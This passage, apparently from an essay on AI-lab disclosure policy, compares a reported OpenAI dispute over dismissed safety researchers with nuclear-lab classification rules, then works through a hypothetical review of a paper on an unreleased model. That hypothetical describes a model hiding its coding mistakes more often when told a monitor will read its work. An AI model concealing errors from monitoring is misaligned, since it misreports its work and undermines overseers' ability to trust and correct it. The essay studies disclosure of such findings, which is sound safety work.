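- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She said she had asked the IT department to remove it, but it had not done so. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

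All three denied leaking information to the press about how hard OpenAI's newest models were to monitor. Balesni said they had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has kept its evidence private and the letter comes from the people it dismissed. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while Korbak and colleagues wrote that staff had to guess what was allowed, and asked for written rules on working with outside safety organisations. This disagreement should be easy to check, since any rules OpenAI wrote down before the events would settle much of it.

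The laboratories' methods might have helped both sides. Korbak could have asked a trained reviewer before sending METR anything doubtful, and there would have been a record of the answer. Balesni's care in removing details would not have been enough at Los Alamos, where authors can't approve their own drafts on sensitive subjects. Wang's access could have expired automatically. Clear rules can still be harsh, and Sandia once dismissed people after three infractions, but staff there at least knew what counted as an infraction.

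OpenAI had a similar dispute in 2024 with Leopold Aschenbrenner, another safety researcher. According to *OpenAI #8*, the main official reason for firing him was a document he had shared with outside researchers. He said the company had told him that he was fired rather than warned because of a memo about its security. Two such disputes in about two and a half years suggest that OpenAI needs a better way to settle what its researchers may share before they share it.

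### Publishing a finding from an unreleased model

Suppose a safety team finds that an unreleased model hides its coding mistakes more often when the instructions mention that a monitor will read its work, and the team wants other developers to know. Anthropic faced a comparable choice about what to disclose with Model 2, and told the public in August 2026 that the model was noticeably better at many internal tasks. Until October, one of Anthropic's stated goals was to be as open as it could about its audits of models, including some internal ones, while protecting its methods for making models more capable.

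The team should first try the experiment on a released model, which would serve the same purpose as the laboratories' unclassified substitute problems. If the behaviour appears there too, the team can publish that result and leave out the unreleased model. But the behaviour may appear only in the unreleased model because it is stronger. In that case a released model can't substitute for it, and other developers have even more reason to hear about the behaviour.

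The draft then goes to a trained reviewer outside the team, who checks each part against the company's guide.

| Part of the draft | Likely decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour and how often it occurs | Publish | Other developers may have the same problem |
| Exact instructions that set it off | Hold until the company has a fix | They may also work on a public model |
| Scores on coding tests | Give a range or leave out | They show rivals how good the next model is |
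| The training step that may have caused it | Describe in general terms | The details are valuable, but readers need a likely cause |

The reviewer also has to read the draft as a whole, because details that are harmless separately can be revealing together. The laboratories know this problem as classification by compilation. In an AI paper, a rival could combine the date of the experiment, the amount of computing and a rough score to work out when the next model will come out and how good it will be.

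The fourth decision is the most likely to cause a quarrel. The team may think other developers need the details to avoid the fault, while the people who designed the training step want to keep them secret. An appeal should go to someone who isn't responsible for the product and who must answer by a set date. An outside evaluator who has seen the full draft could advise whether the shorter version misleads readers. The company might also share the details privately with other developers' safety teams, if the guide allows it.

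Readers of the published paper still couldn't repeat the experiment, because they wouldn't have the model. An evaluator with access inside the company could repeat the experiment and publish whether it gave the same result, without revealing how the company trained the model.
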